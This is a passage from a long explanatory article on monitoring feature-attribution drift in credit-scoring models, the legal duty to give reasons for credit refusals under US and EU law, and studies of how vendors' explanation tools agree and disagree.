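| 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 1.00 | no |

The score penalises changes near the top of the list more heavily, as Amazon intended. But the live attributions affect it only through their order. In the third row, the importance of debts has fallen by almost half and that of missed payments has more than tripled, yet the score is perfect. In the last row, every attribution has fallen by 90%, as would happen if the model started giving nearly all applicants the baseline score.

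Even a complete reversal of the features' ranking can fail to trigger an alert. In Amazon's example, a college admissions model has training attributions of 0.70 for test scores, 0.50 for grades and 0.05 for class rank. Reversing that ranking gives a score of 0.69 and triggers an alert. If the training attributions were 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27, a reversal would give a score of 0.91 and no alert. The score would be the same even if the reversal raised the last feature's attribution from 0.27 to 0.90 and lowered the first's from 0.40 to 0.04.

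An alert also does not identify which input's attribution changed. AWS's *Model Feature Attribution Drift Violations* explains that the log entry has no field for a feature because the score covers all features together. (The sample entry is also confusing because it reports that drift of 0.76 "exceeds threshold 0.9", when the problem is that 0.76 is too low.) An engineer can find the input by looking at the charts, since Clarify publishes each input's average attribution as a separate metric, according to AWS's *CloudWatch Metrics for Feature Drift Analysis*.

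Google compares the sizes of attributions. Its method, as Taly and Sato describe it, averages each input's attributions, ignoring plus and minus signs, and measures how far that average has moved. The result is in the same units as the model's score, and customers can set an alert threshold for each input. In the third row of the table, Google's measure would show a change of 0.25 for debts, and whether that raised an alert would depend on the lender's threshold.

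### Compared with ordinary input drift

Input monitoring compares the distribution of each input in live data with its distribution in the training data or in an earlier period, without running the model. For a categorical input such as the purpose of a loan, one of Google's measures is the largest change in any category's share. At version 1's default threshold of 0.3, a rise in car loans from 20% to 55% of applications would trigger an alert.

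Both kinds of monitoring work without the true outcomes. Measuring input drift requires only the inputs, and measuring attribution drift also requires a model to query. A lender can therefore compute both on the day of the application, even though it may have to wait months to learn who defaulted.

An input chart shows that an input changed, but not whether the change affects the model's predictions. It also usually covers one input at a time, so it can miss a change in how inputs combine. In the invented model from the Shapley example, high credit use alone adds 0.10 to the default score and two missed payments alone add 0.20. Together they add 0.50, of which Shapley values assign 0.20 to credit use and 0.30 to the missed payments. Last month, half of the applicants had only high credit use and half had only missed payments. This month, half have both problems and half have neither.

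Each input's chart is flat because half of the applicants still have each problem. But the average attribution, measured against a borrower with neither problem, has risen from 0.05 to 0.10 for credit use and from 0.10 to 0.15 for missed payments. Google's measure would detect both changes. Amazon's score would stay at 1.00 because missed payments still rank first.

Monitoring attribution drift can also miss a failure when the model doesn't use an input that matters. Taly and Sato give an example in which the outcome occurs when exactly one of two inputs is 1, but the model uses only the first input and predicts the outcome whenever that is 1. The model is always right on the training data, where the second input is always 0, and always wrong on live data, where the second input is always 1. The attributions stay the same because the model gives the second input no weight and the first is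 still 1 half of the time. A chart of the inputs would show the second input jumping from 0 to 1.

Taly and Sato recommend using the two together, but some failures show up in neither. For example, in a recession, the same kinds of applicants might start to default twice as often. Their data would look the same and the model would treat them the same way, so neither chart would change.

### What can set off an alert

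Attributions depend on the model and on the data it receives, and a change in either can cause drift. In the Google incident, the first input lost importance because the data changed, and the other two gained importance because the engineer retrained the model. A chart of attributions would show a similar jump in either case.

If the prediction log records the same model version throughout, the model is not the cause. Google Cloud's *Monitor feature attribution skew and drift* lists other possible causes, including seasonal changes in who uses the service, changes in how a company logs its data, and updates to another model that supplies an input. A seasonal change is a real change in the population, while a logging change may just be a bug. If the model version and the customers changed at around the same time, a team that has kept the old model can separate the two effects by running the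 old model on the new data and the new model on the old data.

Alerts also depend on the explanation tool's settings. Google Cloud's *Feature attributions for classification and regression* warns that attributions may change significantly with the baseline. In Taly and Sato's example, suppose the first input becomes 1 in every case. With a baseline of 0, its average attribution doubles from 0.5 to 1. With a baseline of 0.5, its attribution was either 0.5 or -0.5 before and is always 0.5 now, so the average absolute value stays at 0.5. A team using the first baseline would get an alert and a team using the second would not, even though the model and data are the same. If the second input is still always 0, the model is still right every time, and the alert is a false alarm.

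Google's tool approximates Shapley values by trying a limited number of the orders in which inputs can switch. Google also warns on the same page that attributions "could change dramatically" when a customer raises that number. A team that makes its explanations more precise might therefore trigger an alert. Chance can also trigger one, especially if the tool analyses only a fraction of a small number of requests. With the training attributions of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, live values of 0.46 for debts and 0.44 for income give a score of 1.00, but swapping those two values lowers it to 0.87.

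### Whether attribution drift predicts a loss of accuracy

*Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021), Amazon's paper on the product, describes attribution drift as a possible early signal that accuracy is falling. The 2019 incident fits that description, but it is only one example, and a simple count of missing values would probably have detected the problem too.

Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024), in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, consider it unclear when changes in attribution are a reliable signal. They took four tabular datasets, deleted a quarter of the values in one column, and filled the gaps with the column's average. If changes in the column's attribution tracked the harm to the model's performance, they should have been largest in the rows where the model's error grew most. The correlation between the two ranged from −0.13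 to 0.10 across eight models, which is close to no relationship. Their own method, which estimates the missing outcomes and explains the expected error directly, did better, but its correlations were also mostly below 0.15. The test looked at individual rows, though, so a daily average could still carry a signal that single rows do not.

Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, ran a test closer to what Amazon's alert does. They trained two kinds of tree-based model on several datasets, distorted the test data without retraining, and checked whether the inputs with the largest average attributions kept their rank. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing would score 50%. These are five of their 22 runs.

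| Data and model | AUC before | AUC after | Top three inputs that kept their place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data, random forest | 94.7% | 84.6% | 3 |
| Consumer spending, XGBoost | 85.4% | 79.5% | 3 |
| Crime rates, random forest | 90.2% | 81.1% | 0 |
| Consumer spending, random forest | 87.0% | 86.6% | 1 |
| COMPAS, random forest | 70.8% | 70.7% | 1 |

In the first two rows, the model got much worse but the top of the ranking stayed the same. This can happen when a model gives a corrupted input as much weight as before, which makes its predictions wrong. In the last two rows, the ranking changed but the model was almost as good as before.

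Most of these distortions were artificial, and some were deliberately severe. The one natural test used spending data from 2017 to 2019 for training and data from 2020, the first year of the pandemic, for testing. The random forest lost 1.4 points of AUC with no change in its top five inputs. XGBoost lost 2.7 points, and the ranking of its inputs changed.

Zafar and colleagues also distorted age and race in the COMPAS data. Among people who did not reoffend, the share the model wrongly flagged as likely to reoffend rose from 38% to 70% in the protected group and from 10% to 36% in the other group. Overall accuracy fell by only about four points in each group, and the attributions stayed largely stable, so someone relying on the attribution chart would have missed the increase in wrongful flags.

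They propose combining attributions with other checks, including a drift detector that analyzes all the inputs together. That combination raised an alert in all 22 runs, even when the AUC had fallen by only a hundredth of a point, so it avoided misses but produced false alarms. They acknowledge that people may start to ignore the alerts.

Neither study tested Amazon's score at its 0.90 threshold or Google's measure of size, and there seems to be no published test of how well either measure predicts a loss of accuracy. A lender could run such a test on its own records by comparing past alerts with how the loans from those months turned out, but only for the applicants it accepted.

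## The reasons lenders must give for refusing credit

Attribution charts describe a lender's applicants as a group, but US lenders must also explain each credit refusal to the applicant. Congress added this duty in 1976 to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which prohibits discrimination in lending, and Regulation B contains the detailed rules. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026), the duty has two purposes. It discourages lenders from discriminating, and it shows applicants where they fell short so that they can improve their records or correct errors in them.

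### What the notice must contain

A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses credit, it must either give its reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. According to a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) notice republished by Justia (2024), the reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. Under Regulation B, as quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score or didn't meet the lender's internal standards.

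The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on these notices, also requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system may name only factors that the system scored, and it may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. It must name the real factor, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

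In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the notice must be faithful, even if the true reason does not seem plausible. The lender with the two-row log would break this rule if it used Model 1, which ignores missed payments, and told applicant A that a missed payment was the reason.

The commentary requires little detail, though. A lender can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. A notice can therefore be a short list of factor names with no numbers, and the explanation tool is mainly needed to choose which factors to name.

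When a decision has several stages, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed. If she passes the automated scoring but a loan officer refuses her, the lender must name what the officer reviewed, even if the software scored the same things. If one fact, such as a bankruptcy, triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must name that fact. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, lenders must also disclose the key factors behind a credit score they used, but passing on that list does not satisfy ECOA.

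### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that lenders had to give specific reasons for refusing credit even if their algorithms were too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. A second circular (CFPB, 2023) covered the sample forms in Regulation B, which include a checklist of common reasons. The ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB issues guidance on notifying applicants of credit denials when using AI* (2023) reported that lenders could not tick the closest item if it did not reflect the actual reason. They also had to disclose reasons that might surprise or anger applicants, such as those based on data with no intuitive link to their finances.

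The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents (Federal Register, 2025). It said that it now wanted to issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, that it was cutting back enforcement, and that nobody needed to rely on non-binding documents. These reasons apply to all the withdrawn documents, and none is specific to either circular. The CFPB added that the withdrawal was not necessarily final.

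The circulars only interpreted existing law, so the duty did not change. Shanklin and colleagues note that the Act and the commentary on notices still apply. The commentary makes no exception for complex models. But lenders have lost the clearest official statement that a model's complexity does not excuse them from the duty, and the CFPB plans to limit its enforcement to what the law requires of it. Other federal regulators and the states have overlapping powers.

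In the second change, on 22 April 2026, the CFPB removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, as the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* confirms. Under that test, a lending practice could violate ECOA without intent to discriminate if it had a discriminatory effect that the lender could not justify. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, gives 21 July 2026 as the effective date and lists three subjects that the rule covers: the effects test, statements that discourage people from applying, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The notice of reasons is not among them, and the CFPB's page still lists it as part of Regulation B. A separate rule of 1 May 2026 removed the reasons for refusals from the data that lenders report on small-business loans, but that reporting duty is separate from the duty to tell applicants why they were refused.

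Two lawsuits challenge the April rule. Four organisations, including the National Fair Housing Alliance, filed the first in May. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, and written arguments run until 12 January 2027 (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing group filed the second in October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The CFPB was still defending the rule in November (Perera, 2026, *CFPB Says Anti-Bias Rule Rollback Tracks Fair Lending Law*).

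The April rule also affects which records are useful as evidence. Someone who can add applicants' race or sex to a prediction log can compare refusal rates without access to the model, but unequal rates alone no longer violate Regulation B. The new commentary, quoted in the National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, covers a neutral-looking criterion only if it works as a proxy for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied it intending to favour or disadvantage people. An explanation tool can help show that a model relied on a suspicious input, but it can't show what the lender intended.

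### Finding the principal reasons on a scorecard

The commentary lets the lender choose the method of selecting reasons, but it describes two acceptable ones. Both compare the applicant's score on each factor with an average and select the factors where the applicant's score falls furthest below it. One method uses the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants. Any other method is acceptable if it produces results substantially similar to either one.

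Here is an invented scorecard with a pass mark of 120 points. The applicant scores 75.

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 30 | 45 | 60 |
| Credit use | 20 | 42 | 45 |
| Length of credit history | 25 | 35 | 32 |

Compared with people who just passed, she falls furthest behind on credit use (22 points), followed by payment history (15). Compared with all applicants, she falls furthest behind on payment history (30 points), followed by credit use (25). If the lender gives only one reason, it can lawfully name either, depending on which comparison it uses.

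On a scorecard, each factor has its own points, so anyone with the table can do the subtraction. In a machine-learning model, the effect of one factor can depend on the others, so there may be no separate score to subtract. Shapley values can replace the missing scores. For the scorecard above, they reproduce the first method exactly if the lender averages them over applicants who just passed, because switching a factor adds the same number of points whatever order the factors are switched in. When factors interact, the order matters, and it is less clear what a "substantially similar" result would be.

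### The Wells Fargo procedure

In 2022, Nair and colleagues at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons when a lender uses a complex model. The bank later filed a patent application for it. Shanklin and colleagues describe its steps:

1. Group the model's inputs into factors that an applicant would recognise. Several measures of credit history might become one factor.
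2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. Compute each factor's Shapley value, with the reference profile as the baseline (a version called Baseline Shapley).
4. Name the factors with the largest values.

Grouping related inputs helps avoid impossible applicant records. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) puts a borrower's card balance, credit limit and credit use into one group. Credit use is the balance divided by the limit, so switching only one of the three would make them inconsistent. Grouping also reduces the computation, since exact Shapley values for eight groups require only 256 model outputs.

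The procedure measures changes in log-odds instead of percentages. If $p$ is the predicted chance of default, the score is

$$s=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A 20% chance of default gives a score of −1.39, and a 27% chance gives −0.99. Higher scores are worse for the applicant. Raising the score by 1 always multiplies the odds of default by about 2.7.

The choice of reference matters as much here as it did for Fiddler's explanations. Nair and colleagues discuss several options, including the point closest to the applicant at which the model's decision would change. Their illustration uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile on every input. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the cut-off. The notice has to explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving her, and one of the CFPB's two methods already uses people who barely passed. Such a reference also shows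 her where she fell short, whereas one with an excellent record may highlight differences that did not matter for approval.

The choice of comparison group can change the main reason for a refusal, even when everyone in the group passed. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated an applicant who had recently fallen far behind on a debt and was using 53% of her available credit. In a comparison with a broad sample of people who narrowly passed, her delinquency contributed most to the gap in scores. In a comparison with only people who narrowly passed and had payment histories more like hers, the largest factor was her credit use, which averaged 27% in that group, although neither the model nor her record had changed. Sudjianto also co-wrote the Wells Fargo procedure.

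The same paper distinguishes the reasons for a decision from evidence about default. Suppose a model receives two inputs that record the same delinquency. Once a lender knows one, the other adds no information about the risk of default. The model may still give weight to both, and the notice must describe how the model reached its decision. A lender that chose reasons by asking what best predicts default could therefore name the wrong ones. The same could happen if it used a surrogate that Fiddler had trained on outcomes.

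### A notice that omits the most useful correction

Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which the Wells Fargo procedure leaves out the factors that would help the applicant most if corrected. The applicant has four problems: a short credit history, high credit use, a delinquency, and many inquiries (checks of her credit file by lenders she has applied to). The delinquency adds 3 to her log-odds score and the inquiries add 2.5. The short history and high credit use add 4, but only when they occur together, which brings the total gap between her and the reference to 9.5.

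The extra 4 always appears when the second of the two interacting factors, her credit use and her credit history, switches. Each comes second in half of the orders, so each gets a Shapley value of 2. If the lender gives two reasons, it names the delinquency (3) and the inquiries (2.5), even though correcting either her credit use or her credit history would remove the whole 4.

| What the applicant corrects | Fall in her score |
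|---|---|
| Short history only | 4 |
| High credit use only | 4 |
| Delinquency only | 3 |
| Inquiries only | 2.5 |
| Short history and high credit use | 4 |
| Delinquency and inquiries | 5.5 |
| Delinquency and either short history or high credit use | 7 |

Suppose her score is 3.5 above the cut-off. She could get the loan by paying down her cards, but not by correcting only one of the two named problems. Leaving credit use off the notice would be especially harmful if it was high only because of a mistake in her file. The notice would give her no reason to check that entry, although fixing it would be enough to get her approved.

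A notice listing four reasons would solve the problem here, because it would cover all four factors. If a model had more adverse factors than the lender was willing to list, the notice could still leave out interacting factors.

If the reference profile only just passes, as is usually advised, the applicant's score is about 9.5 above the cut-off. To get the loan, she would have to deal with the delinquency, the inquiries and one of the other two problems, so a notice with two reasons could not tell her everything she needed to do.

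### The case for sharing joint effects

A lender could instead correct each factor on its own and name those with the largest effects. For this applicant, the effects are 4 for the short history, 4 for the credit use, 3 for the delinquency and 2.5 for the inquiries. They add up to 13.5, although the gap is only 9.5, because this method counts the joint effect twice. Nair and colleagues chose Shapley values partly because these values account for interactions and still add up to the gap.

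The double counting would also affect the advice. If the lender gave two reasons, it would name the short history and the high credit use, and correcting both would lower the score by only 4. Correcting the two factors the lender would name under the Wells Fargo procedure would lower it by 5.5. If her score were 5 above the cut-off, she could get the loan by correcting the factors in the Wells Fargo notice but not by correcting those in the alternative notice.

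Measuring factors one at a time can also hide a serious problem. Shanklin and colleagues describe a model that applies a penalty if either of two factors is bad. If both are bad, correcting just one leaves the penalty in place, so each seems to have no effect. With a penalty of 4, Shapley values would assign 2 to each factor. A notice based on one-at-a-time measurements could omit the penalty, even if it was the main reason for the refusal.

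A third option would be to look for the pair of corrections that lowers the score most. In the example, that is the delinquency plus either the short history or the high credit use. Both pairs lower the score by the same amount, but paying down a card is usually quicker than building a longer credit history. To choose between them, the lender would need to know what the applicant can change, which the model's score doesn't include.

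The commentary requires lenders to give the actual principal reasons for a refusal, but it does not define how to rank factors that matter only in combination. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that dividing joint effects among the factors has a sound rationale but does not necessarily help an applicant who wants to fix her record, and they do not propose an alternative. Their conclusion seems right when the applicant receives only a short list of factor names. A lender could go further than the law requires and tell the applicant which factors acted together.

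### European duties to log and to explain

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts logging and explanation in separate articles. It classes software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, and Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help companies identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor a system after it goes on the market, and oversee its operation. Explaining a decision to an applicant is not one of these purposes. The Act specifies minimum contents for the logs of remote biometric identification systems, but not for those of credit-scoring software.

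Articles 19 and 26 require companies that supply or use these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Banks keep these logs with the records financial law already requires.

Article 86 gives people the right to ask an organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" when it uses a high-risk system's output to make a decision that significantly harms them. The explanations must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

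The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. On that timetable, lenders do not yet have to meet the logging duties. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but it depends on the high-risk classification, so it probably has little effect on lenders before December 2027.

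The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic involved when software alone makes a significant decision about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), which the EU's Court of Justice decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her credit as too poor. The company that produced the assessment resisted explaining it in full, citing trade secrets.

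The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. The explanation had to be concise and easy to understand, so handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the computation would not be enough. The Court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be sufficient. If the company believed that the information included trade secrets, it had to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh the two sides' interests.

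That suggestion is closer to the table of corrections above than to a list of Shapley values. Unlike the Wells Fargo notice, it would show the applicant in the counterexample that lower credit use would reduce her score by 4. But it has the weakness of testing one factor at a time. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both of hers are, she might learn that changing either one alone makes no difference. The explanation would have to cover changing both at once.

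### What a complete log would satisfy

Suppose a lender has a complete log of every applicant's inputs, score, cut-off and model version, each step of the decision, and the time of each notice. The table shows which duties the lender could meet with that log alone.

| Duty | Is the log enough? |
|---|---|
| Keep US application records for 25 months | Yes, if it keeps the rows that long |
| Notify the applicant within 30 days | It can prove when the lender sent the notice |
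| Take the reasons from the stage she failed | Yes, for identifying the stage |
| Name the fact behind an automatic refusal | Yes, if it records which rule applied |
| Name the principal reasons on a scorecard | Yes, if it also stores the points for each factor |
| Name the principal reasons for a complex model | No, the lender generally has to query the model |
| Log events under the AI Act | Yes, if it covers the events that Article 12 requires |
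| Explain a decision under Article 86 | Partly: it can show the system's role, but may not show why the score was high |
| Explain the logic under the GDPR | No, the lender also has to describe how the model uses the data |

It makes sense for a lender to compute the reasons when it refuses credit and store them in the log, because it can then still produce them after replacing the model. But the log would contain only the result of the comparison the lender chose that day. If the applicant later found that her file misstated her credit use and asked whether the correct figure would have changed the decision, the lender would have to run the old model again.

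## A test of vendors' explanation tools on the same credit models

A lender that uses a vendor's tool to identify the reasons for a refusal has to check that the tool identifies the right ones. In one of its withdrawn circulars, the CFPB reminded lenders to validate the accuracy of such methods but did not specify how. FinRegLab (2022), a US non-profit that tests financial technology, published a large test of these tools in April of that year with researchers at Stanford's business school. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark et al., 2023) reports the updated results, which may not hold for the versions of the tools on sale today.

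Seven companies took part: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. The researchers hid which result belonged to which company, so nobody can tell from the report how well Fiddler did.

### The data and the models

The data came from one of the three national credit bureaus and covered about 650,000 people who applied for a credit card between November 2011 and May 2012. The models predicted whether an applicant would default within two years.

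The researchers built two simple models and two complex ones. The simple models were a logistic regression and a small neural network, both using 44 features that an automatic procedure had selected. A logistic regression multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds the results, so people can read the coefficients directly. The complex models were XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and a larger neural network. Both used all 652 features. Four of the companies also supplied a total of six models of their own.

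The researchers then randomly picked 3,000 applicants for whom XGBoost predicted more than a 10% chance of default, and treated them as refused. For each applicant and model, five of the companies named the four features that contributed most to the refusal. Three chose the features with the largest positive SHAP values, which are those that most raised the predicted risk. One ranked features by the size of their SHAP values, regardless of sign, and one used LIME. The researchers added two open-source versions of SHAP and two of LIME, for a total of nine tools.

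### Checking reasons without an answer key

The models had learned from real data, so nobody knew the true reasons for their predictions. Blattner and colleagues therefore used two indirect tests and compared each tool's results with those for four features chosen at random.

The neighbour test compares the refused applicant with another who has nearly the same values on the four named features. If those features account for the refusal, the model should usually refuse the neighbour too. The perturbation test changes the four features, improving them where possible, and runs the model again. If the tool named the right features, the predicted risk should fall, perhaps by enough for the model to approve the applicant.

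| How the four features were chosen | Neighbours approved (complex models) | Applicants approved after the change (complex models) | Neighbours approved (logistic regression) | Applicants approved after the change (logistic regression) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest positive SHAP values (4 tools) | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME (3 tools) | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| At random | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

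On the complex models, LIME was barely better than chance, while the tools that used the largest positive SHAP values did well on the neighbour test. They also passed a harder check, in which changing the features they named always lowered the predicted risk by more than changing the features most closely correlated with those.

The two tools that ignored the sign of the SHAP values did worse. With one of them, the model approved 24% of the neighbours. This is probably because a large negative value belongs to a feature that counted in the applicant's favour, such as a long credit history, and a tool that sorts features only by the size of their values can list that feature as a reason for refusal.

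The open-source tools did about as well as the vendors' tools. For this task, a lender would have gained more from choosing the right method and sorting rule than from paying for a product.

For the logistic regression, SHAP did better on the neighbour test and LIME did better on the perturbation test. Blattner and colleagues suggest that LIME improved because it fits a linear formula, which suits this kind of model.

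A false explanation can also pass the neighbour test. In the earlier example of a surrogate model, a lender's model relied only on credit use, but the surrogate attributed refusals to a short time in the job. Of the 1,000 borrowers with a short time in the job, the lender's model would have refused 900, because they also had high credit use. An explanation based on time in the job would therefore pass easily. It would fail the perturbation test, because changing the time in the job would not change the score. The SHAP results on the complex models are more convincing because the same tools did best on both tests.

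Even so, changing the four features that the best tool named got only 15% of applicants approved on the complex models. Many of the 3,000 applicants were far above the cut-off, and each feature has little weight in a model with 652 features. Related features also stayed the same. A complex model might count mortgage payments 30, 60 and 90 days late as separate features, so improving one doesn't change the others.

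### Finding a way to approval

Blattner and colleagues also asked the companies how each applicant could get approved within a year, ideally by changing no more than four features. This goes beyond what US law requires. The researchers told the companies which features could change in that time and how much they usually changed.

| Model | Average number of changes proposed | Applicants approved after the changes | Proposed changes larger than any seen in a year |
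|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8 | 80% | 27% |
| Small neural network | 7 | 66% | 32% |
| XGBoost | 62 | 36% | 25% |
| Large neural network | 137 | 27% | 43% |

The averages combine very different results from individual tools. On XGBoost, one tool got 98% of applicants approved but proposed an average of 235 changes per applicant. Another kept to four changes and got 7% approved. On the logistic regression, one tool got everyone approved with four changes, but more than half of those changes were outside the range the researchers had seen in real applicants.

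For about a third of applicants, the proposed path included none of the four features that the same company had given as reasons for the refusal. Two companies' paths for the same applicant usually had no features in common either. The share of applicants with no overlap ranged from 62% on the logistic regression to 88% on XGBoost.

Blattner and colleagues doubt that better software alone would solve this. An applicant advised to pay down her cards might do it with a personal loan, which would raise a different balance and cancel part of the benefit. Predicting the result requires knowing how one feature affects another, and they argue that the data alone cannot show this.

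### Fair lending and drift

No tool was best on every test. In the fair-lending tests, the vendors identified the features that contributed most to differences between racial groups. Dropping a few of those features did little to reduce the differences and made the models noticeably less accurate. Automated searches for a model that was both accurate and fair worked better.

Another part of the study is relevant to Amazon's and Google's attribution alerts. When the researchers ran their models on applicants from 2010 and 2015, the AUC fell by about 1.5 percentage points. To explain the drop, they picked ten features and resampled the original data so that those ten had the same distribution as in the new data. When they picked the features whose attributions had changed most, this reproduced 97% of the drop for the simple models and 71% for the complex ones. It reproduced only 36% when they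 picked the features whose own values had shifted most.

This is better evidence for attribution drift than the studies described earlier, but only two tools used attribution changes. Their resampled data also changed the spread of predictions 9 to 12 times as much as the real data had, so the match on accuracy may be partly luck. A further test, which also let the relationship between features and default change, had no clear winner.

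### When tools disagree about the same applicant

If two lenders used the same model but different explanation tools, an applicant could get different reasons from each. Pairs of tools that used the largest positive SHAP values shared an average of 2.4 of their four features on the logistic regression and 1.8 on the complex models. Pairs of LIME tools shared an average of 1.1 and 0.3, respectively.

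Blattner and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement among the better tools to features that carry similar information. Their results only partly support this. Sorting the features into 14 kinds of information, such as loan balance or severe delinquency, raised agreement on complex models from 1.8 to 2.25. Agreement passed 3 only when they sorted features into four types of loan. Under that grouping, any two features about credit cards counted as a match.

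For a more general study, *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees cared whether the methods agreed on the top features, their order, and whether each raised or lowered the prediction. They did not mind if the numbers differed, because the methods use different scales.

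Krishna and colleagues developed metrics for these concerns. The two invented explanations below are for the same credit refusal. A plus means that the feature raised the predicted risk.

| Place | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Debts (+) | Debts (+) |
| 2 | Income (+) | Income (−) |
| 3 | Missed payments (+) | Recent inquiries (+) |
| 4 | Age of accounts (+) | Missed payments (+) |

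- Feature agreement is the share of top features that appear in both lists. Here it is three out of four, or 75%.
- Rank agreement counts only shared features in the same place. Debts and income qualify, which gives 50%.
- Sign agreement counts only shared features with the same sign. Debts and missed payments qualify, which also gives 50%.
- Signed rank agreement requires both the same place and the same sign. Only debts qualify, which gives 25%.

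The applicant's income counted against her in explanation A but helped her in explanation B. A lender that looked only at feature agreement would miss this difference and think the explanations were similar.

The researchers compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods, including Integrated Gradients. On a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in closer to opposite orders than identical ones for several defendants. The methods disagreed more on a German credit dataset with 20 features than on COMPAS, which has seven. They also disagreed at least as much on neural networks as on logistic regression. On news articles, where each word is a feature, rank agreement was below 10% for most pairs.

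Results for images were mixed. When the features were whole regions of a picture, LIME and Kernel SHAP had 95% feature agreement, 85% rank agreement and 92% sign agreement. When the features were single pixels, the rankings from Integrated Gradients and another gradient method, SmoothGrad, had a correlation of 0.001.

Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 other people who work with machine learning, to see how they chose between them. Fourteen had faced such conflicts in their own work. Half of those relied on rules of thumb, such as picking their favourite method, the easiest one to implement, or the one with the most recent paper. Another 36% had no clear way to decide. A method's popularity or convenience is a poor guide to whether its explanation accurately describes the model.

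Some disagreement between tools is harmless, since two methods may compare the applicant with different baselines and both be right. But in the lending study, the tools that did well on its tests agreed with each other more, which suggests that some disagreement comes from poor methods. A lender can test its tools before deciding how much a conflict between them matters, although Shanklin and colleagues show that tests of faithfulness can conflict too.

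In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), researchers at Arthur proposed letting developers control, during training, how much different methods' explanations of a model disagree. This could produce models that are easier to explain. But two methods can agree on a wrong explanation, so developers would still have to check the explanations against the model.

When explanation methods disagree, a company can also choose the explanation that suits it. *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* (2024) tested methods that explain a decision by looking for changes to the case that would reverse it. The methods disagreed so much that a dishonest user could choose one to include a particular feature in the explanation or leave it out.

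### After retraining

Explanations can change even if a lender always uses the same tool, because lenders retrain their models. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 XGBoost models on the records of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan. The models differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. They were almost equally accurate, with AUCs between 77.4% and 78.1%.

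For each model, Lin and Wang ranked the 79 features by their total SHAP values, ignoring signs. They measured how well the rankings agreed with Kendall's W:

$$W=\frac{12S}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

Here $m$ is the number of models and $n$ is the number of features. $S$ is the sum of the squared differences between each feature's total rank across all the models and the average total. W is 1 if every model gives the same ranking, and close to 0 if the rankings show no agreement. Lin and Wang got a W of 0.98.

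That figure makes the explanations look more stable than they were. The customer's credit limit ranked first in 96 models, and a two-month payment delay in the latest month ranked second in 93. But the size of the latest bill ranked third in only 56 models. In the middle of the list, one feature had 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st. Features that almost never applied helped to keep W high. For example, an eight-month payment delay in April ranked last in all 100 models, and only two of the 30,000 customers had one.

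Lin and Wang advise lenders to examine unstable features closely before using them in refusal notices. But their rankings cover all customers together, and a feature in the middle of the overall list can be the main reason for refusing one person. They did not measure how often an individual's top four reasons changed. They also kept the data the same, whereas a lender would normally retrain on newer records, which could change the rankings further.

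A new ranking can be correct, because the retrained model may use the features differently, as some of Apicella and colleagues' networks did. But two applicants with identical records could get different reasons if one applied before the retraining and the other after it.

### The case for simpler models

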